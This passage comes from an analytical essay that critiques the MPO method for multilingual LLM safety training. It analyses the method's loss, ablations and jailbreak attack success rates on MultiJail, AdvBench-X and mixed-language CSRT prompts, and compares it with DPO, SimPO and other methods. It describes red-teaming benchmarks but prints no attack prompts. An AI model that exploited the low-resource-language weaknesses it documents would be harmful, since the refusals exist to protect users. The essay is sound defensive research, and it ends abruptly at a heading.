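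Qwen may be another example. Its average gap is 1.87 in English and 1.81 in Chinese. If English sets the target and $\beta = 1.5$, the loss is zero at a Chinese gap of about 1.25, so the average Chinese gap starts well above its target. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen this way, Chinese was the only language in which it became less safe on both MultiJail (from 10.16% to 13.65%) and AdvBench-X (from 1.35% to 3.46%). This evidence is weaker because the changes are small, the 1.25 target depends on $\beta$ having stayed at 1.5 for this run, and they didn't publish the gaps after training.

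The downward pull also affects individual items in languages that are less safe than English on average. If the model handles a request badly in English and well in Korean, MPO will make it handle that request worse in Korean. If the English gap is negative, the loss trains the model to prefer the harmful answer in the other languages too.

There is something to be said for an upper limit, which is the reason IPO has one. Without it, training can keep lowering the probability of harmful answers long after the model has become safe, and each unnecessary update risks damaging something else. But a developer could get most of this benefit without the downward pull by using

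$$\left[\max\left(0,\ \text{RG}^d - \beta\,\text{RG}^t\right)\right]^2,$$

which is the same loss below the target and zero above it. Training would then stop at the English gap and leave larger gaps alone. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this version, so it is unclear how much difference it would make.

### How this differs from IPO, SimPO and DPO

IPO also regresses toward a target, but its target applies to the change from the reference model. The final log-ratio between the two answers should equal the starting log-ratio plus the constant $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau = 0.1$. A pair that starts at −20 should therefore finish at −15, where the IPO loss is zero but the model still assigns the harmful answer a much higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the starting log-ratio is below $-1/(2\tau)$, a perfect IPO score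 leaves the two answers in the wrong order. It suggests using a margin that varies with each example's starting point instead.

In MPO, each pair has to gain the difference between its starting reward gap and its target, so pairs that start lower have to gain more. A hypothetical version of IPO that used per-token averages and required a gain of 1.00 from every pair would keep the differences between languages. In Llama, Arabic would go from 0.60 to 1.60 and Swahili from 0.05 to 1.05, leaving them 0.55 apart. MPO aims for an average gap of 1.58 in both.

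SimPO uses the same per-token gap as MPO, but its loss only ever pushes the gap up. The push is $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\, m_\theta)$, where $m_\theta$ is the gap. Here it is for $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, two of the values that Zhao and colleagues tried, next to the push from MPO with an English gap of 1.58 and $\beta = 1$:

| Current gap | Push from MPO | Push from SimPO |
|---|---|---|
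| 0.05 | 3.06 | 1.64 |
| 0.60 | 1.96 | 1.20 |
| 1.58 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2.50 | −1.84 | 0.06 |

The columns can be compared by pattern but not by size, because each method has its own learning rate. SimPO also makes larger updates on pairs with small gaps, so MPO is not the only method that gives weak languages more weight. SimPO differs in that its updates shrink as the gap grows but never reach zero, and its margin $\gamma$ is the same for every pair.

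DPO, by contrast, gives pairs from strong and weak languages, such as Arabic and Swahili, the same weight at the start of training, when $\Delta_\theta$ is zero for every pair. The same is true of IPO.

DPO's lack of an upper limit seems to have mattered little in these experiments. After training, the MPO version of Llama had a larger reward gap than the DPO version in every language that Zhao and colleagues plotted. A few hundred small updates aren't enough for DPO's gap to grow too large, so any advantage of MPO probably comes from stronger updates at the start rather than from stopping sooner.

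### Noise in the translated pairs

The MPO formula only partly supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the English target addresses bad translations. They argue that methods such as DPO optimize noisy multilingual data directly, whereas MPO relies on a clean signal from English. The English gap does determine how far the target-language gap should move, but the translated texts still determine which sentences become more or less likely. If the Swahili translations are clumsy, MPO can therefore teach a model to write clumsy Swahili, as DPO can.

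The model's likelihood on the dataset affects the size of the updates, although they also claim that this likelihood doesn't dictate it, because $\text{RG}^t$ is calculated from the likelihood and appears in the bracket. A garbled pair with a gap of −2 gets a push of 7.16, more than twice that of the average Swahili pair. Squared errors give outliers a lot of influence, and this push has no upper bound, whereas in DPO the weight on a single pair can never exceed $\beta$.

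*CAPO* (2025), another method for preference training in several languages, reduces the training signal for pairs in which the model barely distinguishes the two answers, on the theory that such pairs are likely to be uncertain or noisy. MPO does the opposite and trains hardest on those pairs. Which approach is better depends on why the gap is small. The pair is worth training on heavily if the model never learned to refuse in Swahili, but it is best ignored if Google Translate garbled it. A developer can't identify the cause from a high English gap, because that shows only that the English version is clear.

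Zhao and colleagues translated the training data with three versions of NLLB, Meta's open translation system, ranging from 600 million to 3.3 billion parameters. MPO beat the competing methods with all three, and its results varied less with translation quality. The stopping point may help, since a bad pair loses its influence once it reaches its target, but the experiment doesn't show that this is the reason.

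### Removing length normalization

Zhao and colleagues tested several parts of MPO by changing them one at a time in Llama-3.1. The three changes in the table below each left the model less safe than it was before any training. The values are attack success rates on MultiJail in percent:

| Version of Llama-3.1 | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
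| Untrained | 14.60 | 20.32 | 16.83 | 52.38 | 49.52 | 37.78 | 31.91 |
| Full MPO | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 4.76 | 12.38 | 10.79 | 5.98 |
| No length normalization | 17.78 | 26.67 | 26.67 | 57.46 | 65.08 | 77.14 | 45.13 |
| KL penalty instead of retention term | 14.60 | 22.54 | 22.54 | 58.73 | 58.10 | 75.87 | 42.06 |
| English gap from the changing model | 56.51 | 48.89 | 46.35 | 70.79 | 81.27 | 84.13 | 64.66 |

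(The published average for full MPO is 5.98, but the six values in the row average 5.50. The last average is calculated from the row.)

Without length normalization, the gap is a difference between total log-probabilities. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to biased gaps, since harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals. This length difference explains why the totals are a poor measure, but not why training on them would make the model so much less safe.

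The two-sided pull could explain this. In the invented pair from the earlier worked example, the totals differ by 198 in English and by 247.5 in Swahili. The Swahili gap per token is far below the English one, so MPO raises it. But the Swahili gap in totals is 49.5 above its target, so the same loss lowers it. Dropping the division by length can therefore reverse the direction of training, most likely in languages that need more tokens. This fits the results, in which the attack success rate doubles in Swahili and barely changes in English, but it is an inference because Zhao and colleagues didn't report the gaps for this version.

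The change also makes the loss much larger. For the invented pair, it would rise from 2.34 in the per-token version to about 2,450. Unless the researchers adjusted $\beta$ or the learning rate to compensate, this experiment changed the strength of the training as well as the definition of the gap.

*CAPO* omits length normalization, arguing that dividing by length unfairly penalizes languages that need more tokens for the same text. This doesn't contradict MPO's use of normalization, because *CAPO* compares two answers in the same language and never needs to put Swahili and English on a common scale. MPO does, but neither totals nor per-token averages are ideal for this, because extra tokens tend to inflate the totals and can shrink the averages. The experiment shows that totals are the worse choice for MPO, at least in Llama, but not that dividing by the number of tokens is the best one.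 Dividing by the number of characters, or by the length of the English original, might avoid both problems.

### Replacing the retention term with a KL penalty

Preference training usually restrains a model by penalizing changes in its output. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions separate. Zhao and colleagues chose to restrain hidden states because earlier work had found that changing these states is a more effective way to control behavior. When they used a KL penalty instead, the average attack success rate on MultiJail was 42.06%. (Removing the retention term altogether did not hurt safety. Its job is to protect general ability.)

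Their explanation is that the KL penalty restricts the model too much for the gaps to change. This is plausible, though possibly incomplete. To refuse more often in Swahili, a model has to change its predictions in Swahili, and a KL penalty that covers Swahili text discourages that change. The English rate of 14.60% is identical to the untrained model's, which is expected if the model hardly changed.

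But a penalty that only kept the model from changing would have left the Swahili rate near 38% instead of letting it rise to 76%. Something in this version made the model worse, and Zhao and colleagues don't say what. They also don't report the penalty's weight or whether they tried others. DPO, whose derivation includes a KL penalty, still reduced Llama's average to 14.65%. The result is therefore evidence against one combination of MPO and a KL penalty, but not a general reason to avoid such penalties in multilingual safety training.

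### Why the English gap has to stay frozen

A developer could also compute the English gap with the model in training instead of the reference model. This seems reasonable at first, since the aim is for the languages to agree, and it would let the target rise if the model became safer in English. Zhao and colleagues tried it on all three models. They searched over learning rates, numbers of passes and values of $\beta$, and kept the best result for each model. The first three columns of numbers are average attack success rates on MultiJail in percent, and the last two are average MT-Bench scores out of 10:

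| Model | Untrained | Frozen target | Changing target | MT-Bench, frozen | MT-Bench, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.91 | 5.98 | 64.66 | 5.25 | 5.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.95 | 6.77 | 7.99 | 6.80 | 6.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.62 | 30.32 | 35.08 | 5.90 | 5.72 |

The changing target is worse in every case, but it is a disaster only for Llama. Gemma and Qwen still end up somewhat safer than they were before training. (For Qwen, the frozen target comes from Chinese, its other dominant language.)

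The gradient shows what goes wrong. Now that both gaps depend on the weights, it is

$$2\left(\beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d\right)\left(\beta\,\nabla_\theta \text{RG}^t - \nabla_\theta \text{RG}^d\right).$$

(The published version puts $\beta$ in front of both terms in the last bracket, which is correct only when $\beta = 1$.) If the Swahili gap is below the English one, an update still raises the Swahili gap, but it now also lowers the English gap, because either change brings the two closer together. The loss is zero whenever the gaps match, even if both are zero or negative, so it doesn't penalize a model that is equally unsafe in every language.

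A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1, that each language's gap can move independently, and that all the gaps respond equally to an update. Every update then lowers the English gap by as much as it raises the other language's gap, so the sum of all the gaps stays constant, and training would end with every language at the average. The gaps that Zhao and colleagues published for Llama in six languages average 0.49. English would therefore fall from 1.58 to 0.49, because the other five languages all have smaller gaps.

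This accounts for the damage in English, where Llama's attack success rate rose from 14.60% to 56.51%, but not for the damage in Swahili. There, the gap should have risen from 0.05 to 0.49 and the attack success rate should have fallen, but the attack success rate more than doubled. Zhao and colleagues suggest that both gaps can collapse toward zero and that the moving target makes training unstable, which would explain more of the damage. They didn't publish the gaps after this training, so readers can't check this. They also don't explain why the retention term failed to protect English in Llama, or why Gemma's English attack success rate fell from 2.54% to 1.59%.

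A developer could separate the two possible causes by recomputing the English gap with the current model at each step but treating it as a constant when calculating the gradient. The target could still move, but the loss would no longer directly push it down. If Llama recovered, that direct push would be the main problem; otherwise, the problem would be the lack of a stable target.

### Matching the separation between prompts

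*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), introduces *Multilingual Spatial Margin Gap-based Optimization* (SMO). SMO also uses English as the standard for each example, but it measures the model's internal representations. Only the paper's abstract appears to be public so far, and it gives no formula for the loss.

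SMO builds on its researchers' finding that the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts overlap in low-resource languages. They call the shortfall in separation relative to English the spatial margin gap and report that it correlates strongly with attack success rates. SMO uses each example's gap as its training signal and is also designed to preserve the model's performance in English. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it reportedly cut attack success rates in low-resource languages to nearly zero, and often to exactly zero, while general multilingual performance stayed strong. These results can't be compared with MPO's 92.38% attack success rate for Qwen on the Swahili prompts in MultiJail, because the tests and the method of counting irrelevant answers aren't given in the SMO abstract.

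Whether poor separation causes the problem is disputed. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in lower-resource languages, but that this information does not trigger a refusal. The researchers improved safety in those languages without changing any weights, by taking the harmfulness signal from high-resource languages and adjusting how it feeds into refusal while the model was running.

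The two findings are less contradictory than the title suggests, because the separation in Swahili could be weaker than in English and still strong enough to support a refusal if the rest of the model used it properly. The disagreement is about which weakness a developer should fix. SMO's low attack success rates don't settle this, because training that widens the separation may also strengthen its connection to refusal.

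MPO doesn't depend on either diagnosis because it trains on the probabilities of the answers and doesn't specify how the model should change internally. Zhao and colleagues examined Llama's hidden states before and after MPO by appending a safe or an unsafe answer to each harmful prompt and plotting the final layer in two dimensions. In the original model, the safe and unsafe groups were distinct in English but overlapped in Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. After MPO, they were much easier to tell apart in all three. Because these states include the answers, the plots show that the model separates refusals from harmful answers better than before, but not whether it better separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is what SMO trains.

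## Safety results in the languages used for training

MPO lowered the average attack success rate of all three models that Zhao and colleagues trained with it. Llama-3.1 became much safer and Gemma-2 somewhat safer, but Qwen2.5 stayed unsafe in the languages where it had been least safe.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same 700 pairs with nine other methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the refusals and doesn't use the harmful answers. The other eight were preference methods: DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, KTO, rDPO, R-DPO and CPO. KTO uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. rDPO corrects for an assumed share of pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers are swapped. R-DPO corrects for differences in length, and CPO drops DPO's reference model and adds a term for imitating the preferred answer. The researchers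 tuned every method but don't say what data they used to choose the settings.

### Llama-3.1 on MultiJail

These are Llama's attack success rates in percent. MultiJail has no Japanese prompts, so the table covers five of the six target languages.

| Method | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.60 | 20.32 | 16.83 | 52.38 | 49.52 | 37.78 | 31.91 |
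| MPO | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 4.76 | 12.38 | 10.79 | 5.98 |
| ORPO | 9.52 | 2.86 | 1.27 | 15.24 | 18.73 | 21.27 | 11.48 |
| DPO | 6.35 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 15.87 | 22.86 | 37.14 | 14.65 |
| KTO | 4.76 | 6.67 | 4.76 | 21.59 | 30.79 | 42.86 | 18.57 |
| IPO | 7.62 | 5.08 | 2.22 | 24.44 | 36.51 | 38.73 | 19.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.70 | 9.84 | 8.57 | 31.43 | 31.75 | 39.37 | 22.28 |
| SimPO | 9.21 | 8.25 | 7.30 | 30.48 | 40.63 | 42.22 | 23.02 |
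| R-DPO | 10.16 | 14.29 | 9.84 | 35.87 | 42.22 | 46.67 | 26.51 |
| rDPO | 15.24 | 14.13 | 18.73 | 44.29 | 50.79 | 56.83 | 33.34 |
| CPO | 22.85 | 41.26 | 38.10 | 29.21 | 66.98 | 66.98 | 44.23 |

DPO and ORPO do nearly as well as MPO in Chinese and Arabic, except that ORPO does slightly better than MPO in Arabic. The methods differ more in Swahili, where seven of the nine alternatives to MPO left Llama less safe than before training. DPO reduced the number of failures in Swahili from 119 to 117 out of 315 prompts, while MPO reduced it to 34.

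DPO's failure in Swahili seems to depend on the test. On the Swahili part of AdvBench-X, DPO cut Llama's attack success rate from 48.56% to 18.23%, and MPO cut it to 5.37%. AdvBench consists of blunt instructions to do something harmful. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how MultiJail was built from 15 prompts in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke a model into harmful answers, with only the first sentence of each conversation kept. An opening sentence may be less obviously harmful than a direct order, and DPO may have taught Llama to refuse only the obvious cases. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

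SimPO is probably the most informative comparison because it uses the same per-token reward gap as MPO. Its average is 23.02%, almost four times MPO's, so length normalization alone can't explain MPO's lead. However, SimPO's loss also has a different shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the English target.

### Other models and tests

MPO had the lowest average for every model on every test. The table shows average attack success rates in percent, with the best of the nine alternatives in each row:

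| Model | Test | Untrained | DPO | Best alternative | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 31.91 | 14.65 | 11.48 (ORPO) | 5.98 |
| | AdvBench-X | 20.86 | 5.40 | 3.51 (ORPO) | 2.27 |
| | CSRT | 18.10 | 5.71 | 3.49 (IPO) | 1.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 10.95 | 10.64 | 8.78 (ORPO) | 6.77 |
| | AdvBench-X | 3.71 | 2.72 | 2.57 (ORPO) | 1.97 |
| | CSRT | 4.76 | 5.71 | 4.78 (KTO) | 1.90 |
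| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail | 37.62 | 36.03 | 33.18 (R-DPO) | 30.32 |
| | AdvBench-X | 25.26 | 23.89 | 23.48 (fine-tuning) | 18.24 |
| | CSRT | 34.60 | 37.46 | 30.16 (ORPO) | 26.35 |

Gemma had less room to improve. MPO reduced its failures on MultiJail from 207 to 128 out of 1,890 answers, compared with 166 for ORPO. In Bengali the two methods are nearly tied, with 52 and 54 failures. Zhao and colleagues report no repeat runs, so it's hard to know whether MPO's lead of two percentage points on Gemma would hold if the models were trained again. The lead on Llama is too large for this to matter much.

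The CSRT results are more impressive than their small numbers suggest, because CSRT prompts mix languages and none of the training pairs do. On Gemma, MPO more than halved the attack success rate, while all nine alternatives raised it slightly. Gemma's safety gains from MPO therefore extended beyond prompts written in a single language.

The Qwen figures come from the version that used Chinese as the target. With English as the target, MPO averaged 35.61% on MultiJail, worse than four of the nine alternatives, including plain fine-tuning. It still beat all nine on AdvBench-X (22.98%) and CSRT (27.94%).

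Zhao and colleagues also tried MPO on Aya-101, a model designed to cover 101 languages. Its average on AdvBench-X fell from 36.90% to 21.21%, with improvements in all seven languages. Bengali fell from 58.08% to 31.35% and Swahili from 53.93% to 39.23%. They justify using English as the target by saying that Aya's safety in English is well established, but Aya failed to refuse 17.88% of the English prompts, compared with 1.54% for Llama. This weak standard may be one reason the trained model remained fairly unsafe. They didn't train Aya with any of the other methods, so the result doesn't show whether MPO helps this model more than DPO would.

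### Irrelevant answers and the Qwen result

Because irrelevant answers count as successful attacks, Qwen's 98.10% attack success rate in Swahili may mostly reflect its poor Swahili. GPT-4o's three labels distinguish irrelevant answers from unsafe ones, but Zhao and colleagues didn't publish separate counts, so it's unclear how many of Qwen's 309 failures on 315 Swahili prompts were unsafe.

Deng and colleagues used similar labels, but their main measure was the unsafe rate, which doesn't count irrelevant answers as unsafe. A developer who wants to know how much dangerous material a model gives out needs this measure. The stricter rule counts irrelevant answers as successful attacks, which has the advantage that a training method can't improve its score by turning harmful answers into gibberish. But the rule also misses some real changes. If training taught Qwen enough Swahili to answer harmful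 requests that it used to misunderstand, the model would become more dangerous, but its attack success rate would not change.

The evidence that the judge agrees with humans is weaker than the kappa of 0.86 suggests. Deng and colleagues measured that agreement on ChatGPT's answers to 15 prompts in 30 languages, with GPT-4 as the judge. Zhao and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o, on weaker models. The human labelers also read English translations, as the judge did, so the kappa doesn't capture translation errors, which matter most when the original answer is in broken Swahili.

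Zhao and colleagues attribute Qwen's poor results in Bengali and Swahili to its weak command of both languages. Their scores for the untrained models support this only for Swahili. In the table below, MT-Bench is scored out of 10, and the other scores are percentages. M-MMLU is a translated multiple-choice exam on general knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, and MGSM is a set of translated school math problems.

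| | Llama, Bengali | Qwen, Bengali | Llama, Swahili | Qwen, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 3.98 | 4.49 | 3.98 | 2.37 |
| M-MMLU | 41.40 | 43.20 | 40.60 | 31.50 |
| MGSM | 12.40 | 35.20 | 40.80 | 6.40 |
| MultiJail ASR, untrained | 49.52 | 73.02 | 37.78 | 98.10 |
| MultiJail ASR after MPO | 12.38 | 53.65 | 10.79 | 92.38 |

In Swahili, Qwen is far behind Llama on all three ability tests and close to guessing on M-MMLU. A hundred translated items can't teach a model a language, and Qwen still failed on 98% to 99% of the Swahili prompts after training with each of the nine alternatives to MPO. MPO lowered the failure rate to 92.38%, which means Qwen produced a recognizable refusal 24 times instead of 6.

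In Bengali, however, Qwen scores higher than Llama on all three tests, yet its rate of failing to refuse after MPO is still more than four times Llama's. Weak language ability therefore can't be the main reason for the difference. MPO's choice of target can't be either, because the other nine methods don't use that target and also left Qwen's Bengali rate between 58% and 71%. Qwen may need more or larger updates than Llama before its behavior changes, or GPT-4o may have labeled many of Qwen's Bengali answers irrelevant for some reason that the ability tests don't detect. The three-way split would help to decide between these explanations.

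*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) objects more broadly to reducing safety to one rate per language. It uses item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized exams, to find weaknesses in particular combinations of concept and language that the overall rate hides. Its statistical model predicted whether a language model would safely refuse an unsafe prompt, with an AUC of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Reporting Qwen's unsafe and irrelevant answers separately would be much simpler and would already help a lot.

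### Why Llama also became safer in English

English was meant only as the standard for the other languages, but Llama's English failures on MultiJail also fell, from 46 prompts to 7. The other five languages, including Swahili and Bengali, all finished below the original English failure rate of 14.60%. They should have ended up near that rate if MPO had only copied English behavior.

The loss doesn't obviously explain this. The 700 training pairs include 100 in English, but Zhao and colleagues don't say whether MPO also treats English as a target language. If it does, Llama's English loss starts at zero, because its $\beta$ is 1 and the two gaps are identical, and any change in the English gap then increases the loss. Otherwise, nothing in the reward-gap part of the loss refers to the model's current English behavior. Neither version directly trains the model to refuse more often in English.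 The retention term isn't responsible either, because the English rate was 2.23% without it.

The likeliest cause is spillover. All the languages share the same weights, so an update that makes a refusal more likely in Korean and Arabic will probably also make one more likely in English. The tests with constant targets fit this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues set the target to 0.5, far below Llama's average English gap of 1.58, the English attack success rate still fell, to 10.16%. With a target of 1.0 it fell to 2.86%. If English had simply followed the target down, it should have become less safe in both cases. (At 0.1 it did become less safe, with a rate of 25.08%.)

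DPO, KTO and IPO lowered the English rate as well, to between 4.76% and 7.62%. These methods train directly on the English pairs, so the decrease isn't evidence that refusals spread from one language to another. It does show that Llama's English safety had room for improvement, which makes it harder to treat English as a finished standard.

The scoring of harmless answers may also play a part. Deng and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it either refused or contained nothing harmful, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe their safe category as meaningful refusals only. Suppose Llama answers a malicious but vague MultiJail prompt with sensible advice against the act. This reply is safe under the first definition but has no clear category under the second. If GPT-4o labeled such replies as failures, a model could improve its score by refusing prompts it used to answer harmlessly. Before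 training, Llama's English failure rate was only 1.54% on AdvBench-X, where the instructions are blunt and a refusal is nearly always the right response. It is therefore plausible that some of the 46 MultiJail failures were not very harmful.

Zhao and colleagues don't comment on the improvement in English. They plot Llama's reward gaps after training but don't give the numbers. The plot's scale ends at about 1.75, so the English gap can't have risen far above 1.58. If it barely moved while failures fell by 85%, the gap doesn't measure whatever changed in Llama's English answers. Training once without the English pairs would test the spillover explanation, and a person could read the 46 original failures to see how many were harmful.

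### Worse translations and more data

In the NLLB experiment, MPO outperformed DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO with all three translators. The other methods' results varied considerably, even between the better translations. MultiJail is a suitable test because native speakers translated its prompts, so a model that had only learned to recognize the phrasing of machine translation would do badly.

The experiment shows that MPO doesn't depend on Google Translate, but it is weaker evidence that MPO resists noise. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the three translations and used the size of the translation model as a stand-in. Without repeat runs, it is also unclear how much of the variation in the other methods came from the translations rather than from ordinary differences between training runs. A more direct test would corrupt a known share of the Swahili pairs, for example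 by swapping the two answers, and measure how quickly each method deteriorates.

In the other test, Zhao and colleagues increased the number of pairs per language from 100 to 200, 300 and 400. MPO's results stayed about the same. The other methods gained little, and some got worse with the largest sets. The researchers conclude that a better training signal helps far more than additional data.

This result partly answers the objection that the main comparison gave DPO too little training, at about 175 small updates. If DPO had only needed more training, four times as many pairs should have helped it catch up. But with the number of passes held constant, four times the data also means four times as many updates. DPO keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in every pair, whereas MPO stops at its target gap. The other methods may therefore have declined because of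 too much training rather than too much data. The test also stops at 400 machine-translated items from one English source, so it shows little about the effect of data in general, including what a few thousand prompts written by Swahili speakers would do.

### Other ways of carrying English abilities over

MPO is not the only way to use a model's English ability to improve its other languages. Zhao and colleagues also compared it with three methods that do this without matching reward gaps:

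- SDRRL has the model learn from its own answers in a high-resource language.
- CLA trains the model to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly in every language, and to follow instructions across languages.
- LENS moves the shared part of the model's internal representations closer to English and the language-specific part further away.

Their attack success rates on MultiJail, again for Llama and in percent, were:

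| Method | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.60 | 20.32 | 16.83 | 52.38 | 49.52 | 37.78 | 31.91 |
| SDRRL | 4.76 | 4.13 | 3.81 | 18.41 | 21.90 | 21.59 | 12.43 |
| CLA | 11.75 | 15.24 | 12.87 | 43.49 | 42.54 | 55.56 | 30.24 |
| LENS | 16.09 | 60.95 | 25.08 | 55.24 | 60.95 | 80.32 | 49.77 |
| MPO | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 4.76 | 12.38 | 10.79 | 5.98 |

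CLA barely changed the average, and LENS made Llama much less safe. These two are somewhat unfair opponents, since their purpose is to improve general ability in weaker languages and neither has a term for refusals. A model that understands Swahili better may also become better at following harmful instructions in Swahili, which could be what happened with LENS. (Zhao led the development of LENS too, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain its result.)

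SDRRL, a stronger baseline, cut Llama's average failure rate by more than half. Its Swahili rate was 21.59%, compared with 37.14% for DPO and about the same as ORPO's. So a model can become much safer by learning from its own answers in a stronger language, without using a reward gap. MPO had half as many Swahili failures as SDRRL (34 versus 68), but comparing MPO with SDRRL and ORPO, rather than with the untrained model, is probably the fairest way to measure what gap matching adds for Llama.

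## Does the target have to be English?

MPO differs from DPO, ORPO and SDRRL in several ways, so its lead over them doesn't show that the English target is responsible. A cleaner test keeps the MPO loss and changes only the target. Zhao and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1, replacing the English reward gap first with constants and then with the reward gaps of other languages. They conclude that the English gap on each example is the best target. Their results support a weaker claim, that the target has to be about the right size and English is a convenient source for it.

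### The same number for every example

The constant-target runs use the same target for every pair in every language, however strongly the model refuses that item in English. The most useful constant is 1.58, the average English gap in the training data. It keeps the overall level of the English target but removes the differences between examples, so comparing it with MPO shows how much those differences matter.

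Zhao and colleagues describe the gains from this constant as limited and conclude that example-by-example targets are better. Here are their MultiJail results, converted from percentages into failures on 315 prompts per language, with the average MT-Bench score out of 10:

| Target | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Total failures | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
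| None (untrained) | 46 | 64 | 53 | 165 | 156 | 119 | 603 | 5.17 |
| Constant 1.58 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 44 | 97 | 5.17 |
| English gap on each example (MPO) | 7 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 39 | 34 | 104 | 5.25 |

The constant cut failures by 84%, a large reduction. It left an attack success rate of 5.13%, compared with 5.50% for MPO (5.98% in the published average). MPO had 1 to 10 fewer failures in four of the six languages. The constant did better in Arabic and had about half as many failures as MPO in Bengali. Without repeat runs, differences of this size amount to a tie on safety.

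MPO leads by 0.08 points on MT-Bench, which could easily be chance on a test with 80 questions per language. The lead comes from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. The model trained with the constant scores slightly higher in Bengali and Swahili, the two languages that most need help. Its average equals the untrained model's, so training with the constant didn't lower general ability overall.

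"Limited" may mean limited compared with larger constants, since a target of 2.0 lowers the attack success rate to 2.12%. But MPO's gains are also limited by that standard, and the larger constants noticeably damage general ability.

### What matching each example adds

The loss itself shows how little separates the two methods. Write $c$ for the average English gap, and take $\beta = 1$, as in Llama. For any one target language, the MPO loss is then

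$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\text{RG}^t - c)^2\right] - 2\,\text{Cov}(\text{RG}^t, \text{RG}^d) + \text{Var}(\text{RG}^d).$$

The first term on the right is the loss for a constant target of $c$. The last term is the spread of the English gaps, which training can't change because they come from the frozen model. The remaining term, the covariance, measures how much the two languages' gaps rise and fall together. Example-level matching therefore adds only an incentive for the Swahili gap to be large on items where the English gap is large and small on items where it is small.

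Suppose two items have English gaps of 2.58 and 0.58. The constant target would be 1.58 for both, while MPO would use each item's own English gap. Whether MPO's varying targets help depends on why the English gaps differ. If the second request is borderline, a weaker preference for refusing makes sense. If its gap is small because the model has a blind spot, or because the harmful answer uses very predictable wording, MPO copies the blind spot or the accident of wording into six more languages.

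All 100 training prompts are supposed to be harmful, so it isn't obvious why a model should prefer refusal less strongly on some of them. Any benefit would probably show up on borderline requests, which neither MultiJail nor MT-Bench is designed to test. A developer could check for a benefit by shuffling the English gaps among the items, which keeps their average and spread but no longer pairs each item with its own gap. If the shuffled version did as well as MPO, that would suggest the example-level signal adds nothing.

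### Targets from other languages

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the English gap on each example with the Arabic, Swahili or Bengali one. All three did worse than English, which they take as evidence that the dominant language gives a more reliable and higher-quality signal. But those languages also have much smaller gaps, so the experiment changed the size of the target along with its source. The paper doesn't compare these runs with the constant-target runs. Sorting both sets by average target gives the following:

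| Source of the target | Average target | Average ASR on MultiJail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali gaps | 0.04 | 58.20 |
| Swahili gaps | 0.05 | 44.50 |
| Constant | 0.10 | 56.91 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 21.17 |
| Arabic gaps | 0.60 | 16.99 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 7.20 |
| Constant | 1.58 | 5.13 |
| English gaps (MPO) | 1.58 | 5.50 |
| Constant | 2.00 | 2.12 |

The attack success rate falls almost steadily as the target rises, wherever the target comes from. A straight line between the results for the constants 0.5 and 1.0 predicts a rate of about 18% for a target of 0.60, close to the 17% that the Arabic gaps gave. The size of the target may therefore explain most of the difference between English and the other languages. This inference combines two sets of runs and rests on one model and one run per target.

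Arabic is also the best case for separating the effect of the gap's size from that of the target's quality. On MultiJail, the untrained Llama is nearly as safe in Arabic as in English. If reliable refusals made a language a good target, Arabic should have worked nearly as well as English. Using Arabic as the target left three times as many failures as using English, as expected from its smaller gap.

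The paper also understates the benefit of using Arabic as the target. It reports no effective safety improvement from any of the three languages, but the Arabic target cut Llama's average attack success rate almost in half, from 31.91% to 16.99%. That is lower than the rate for seven of the nine competing methods, including IPO, KTO and SimPO. The rate rose only in Swahili, from 37.78% to 46.35%.

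The size of the average target gap doesn't fully explain the results, since the Bengali and Swahili targets have almost the same average but their results differ by 14 percentage points. That difference could be ordinary variation between training runs. It could also come from the individual examples, because an average near zero probably includes many negative gaps, and on those the loss trains the model to prefer the harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues didn't publish the spread of the gaps or say whether the retention term still protected English in these runs or switched to the new source language.

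Both the Arabic target and the constant of 0.5 are at least ten times Llama's starting gap in Swahili, so training should have raised that gap and made the model safer. Instead, the Swahili attack success rate rose to about 45% with both targets. Either the gap didn't rise, or a moderately larger gap on the training pairs isn't enough to change what the model writes.

A direct test would be to multiply Llama's Arabic gaps by about 2.6, so that they average 1.58. If the size of the gaps is what matters, these scaled targets should work about as well as the English ones.

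### What English still contributes

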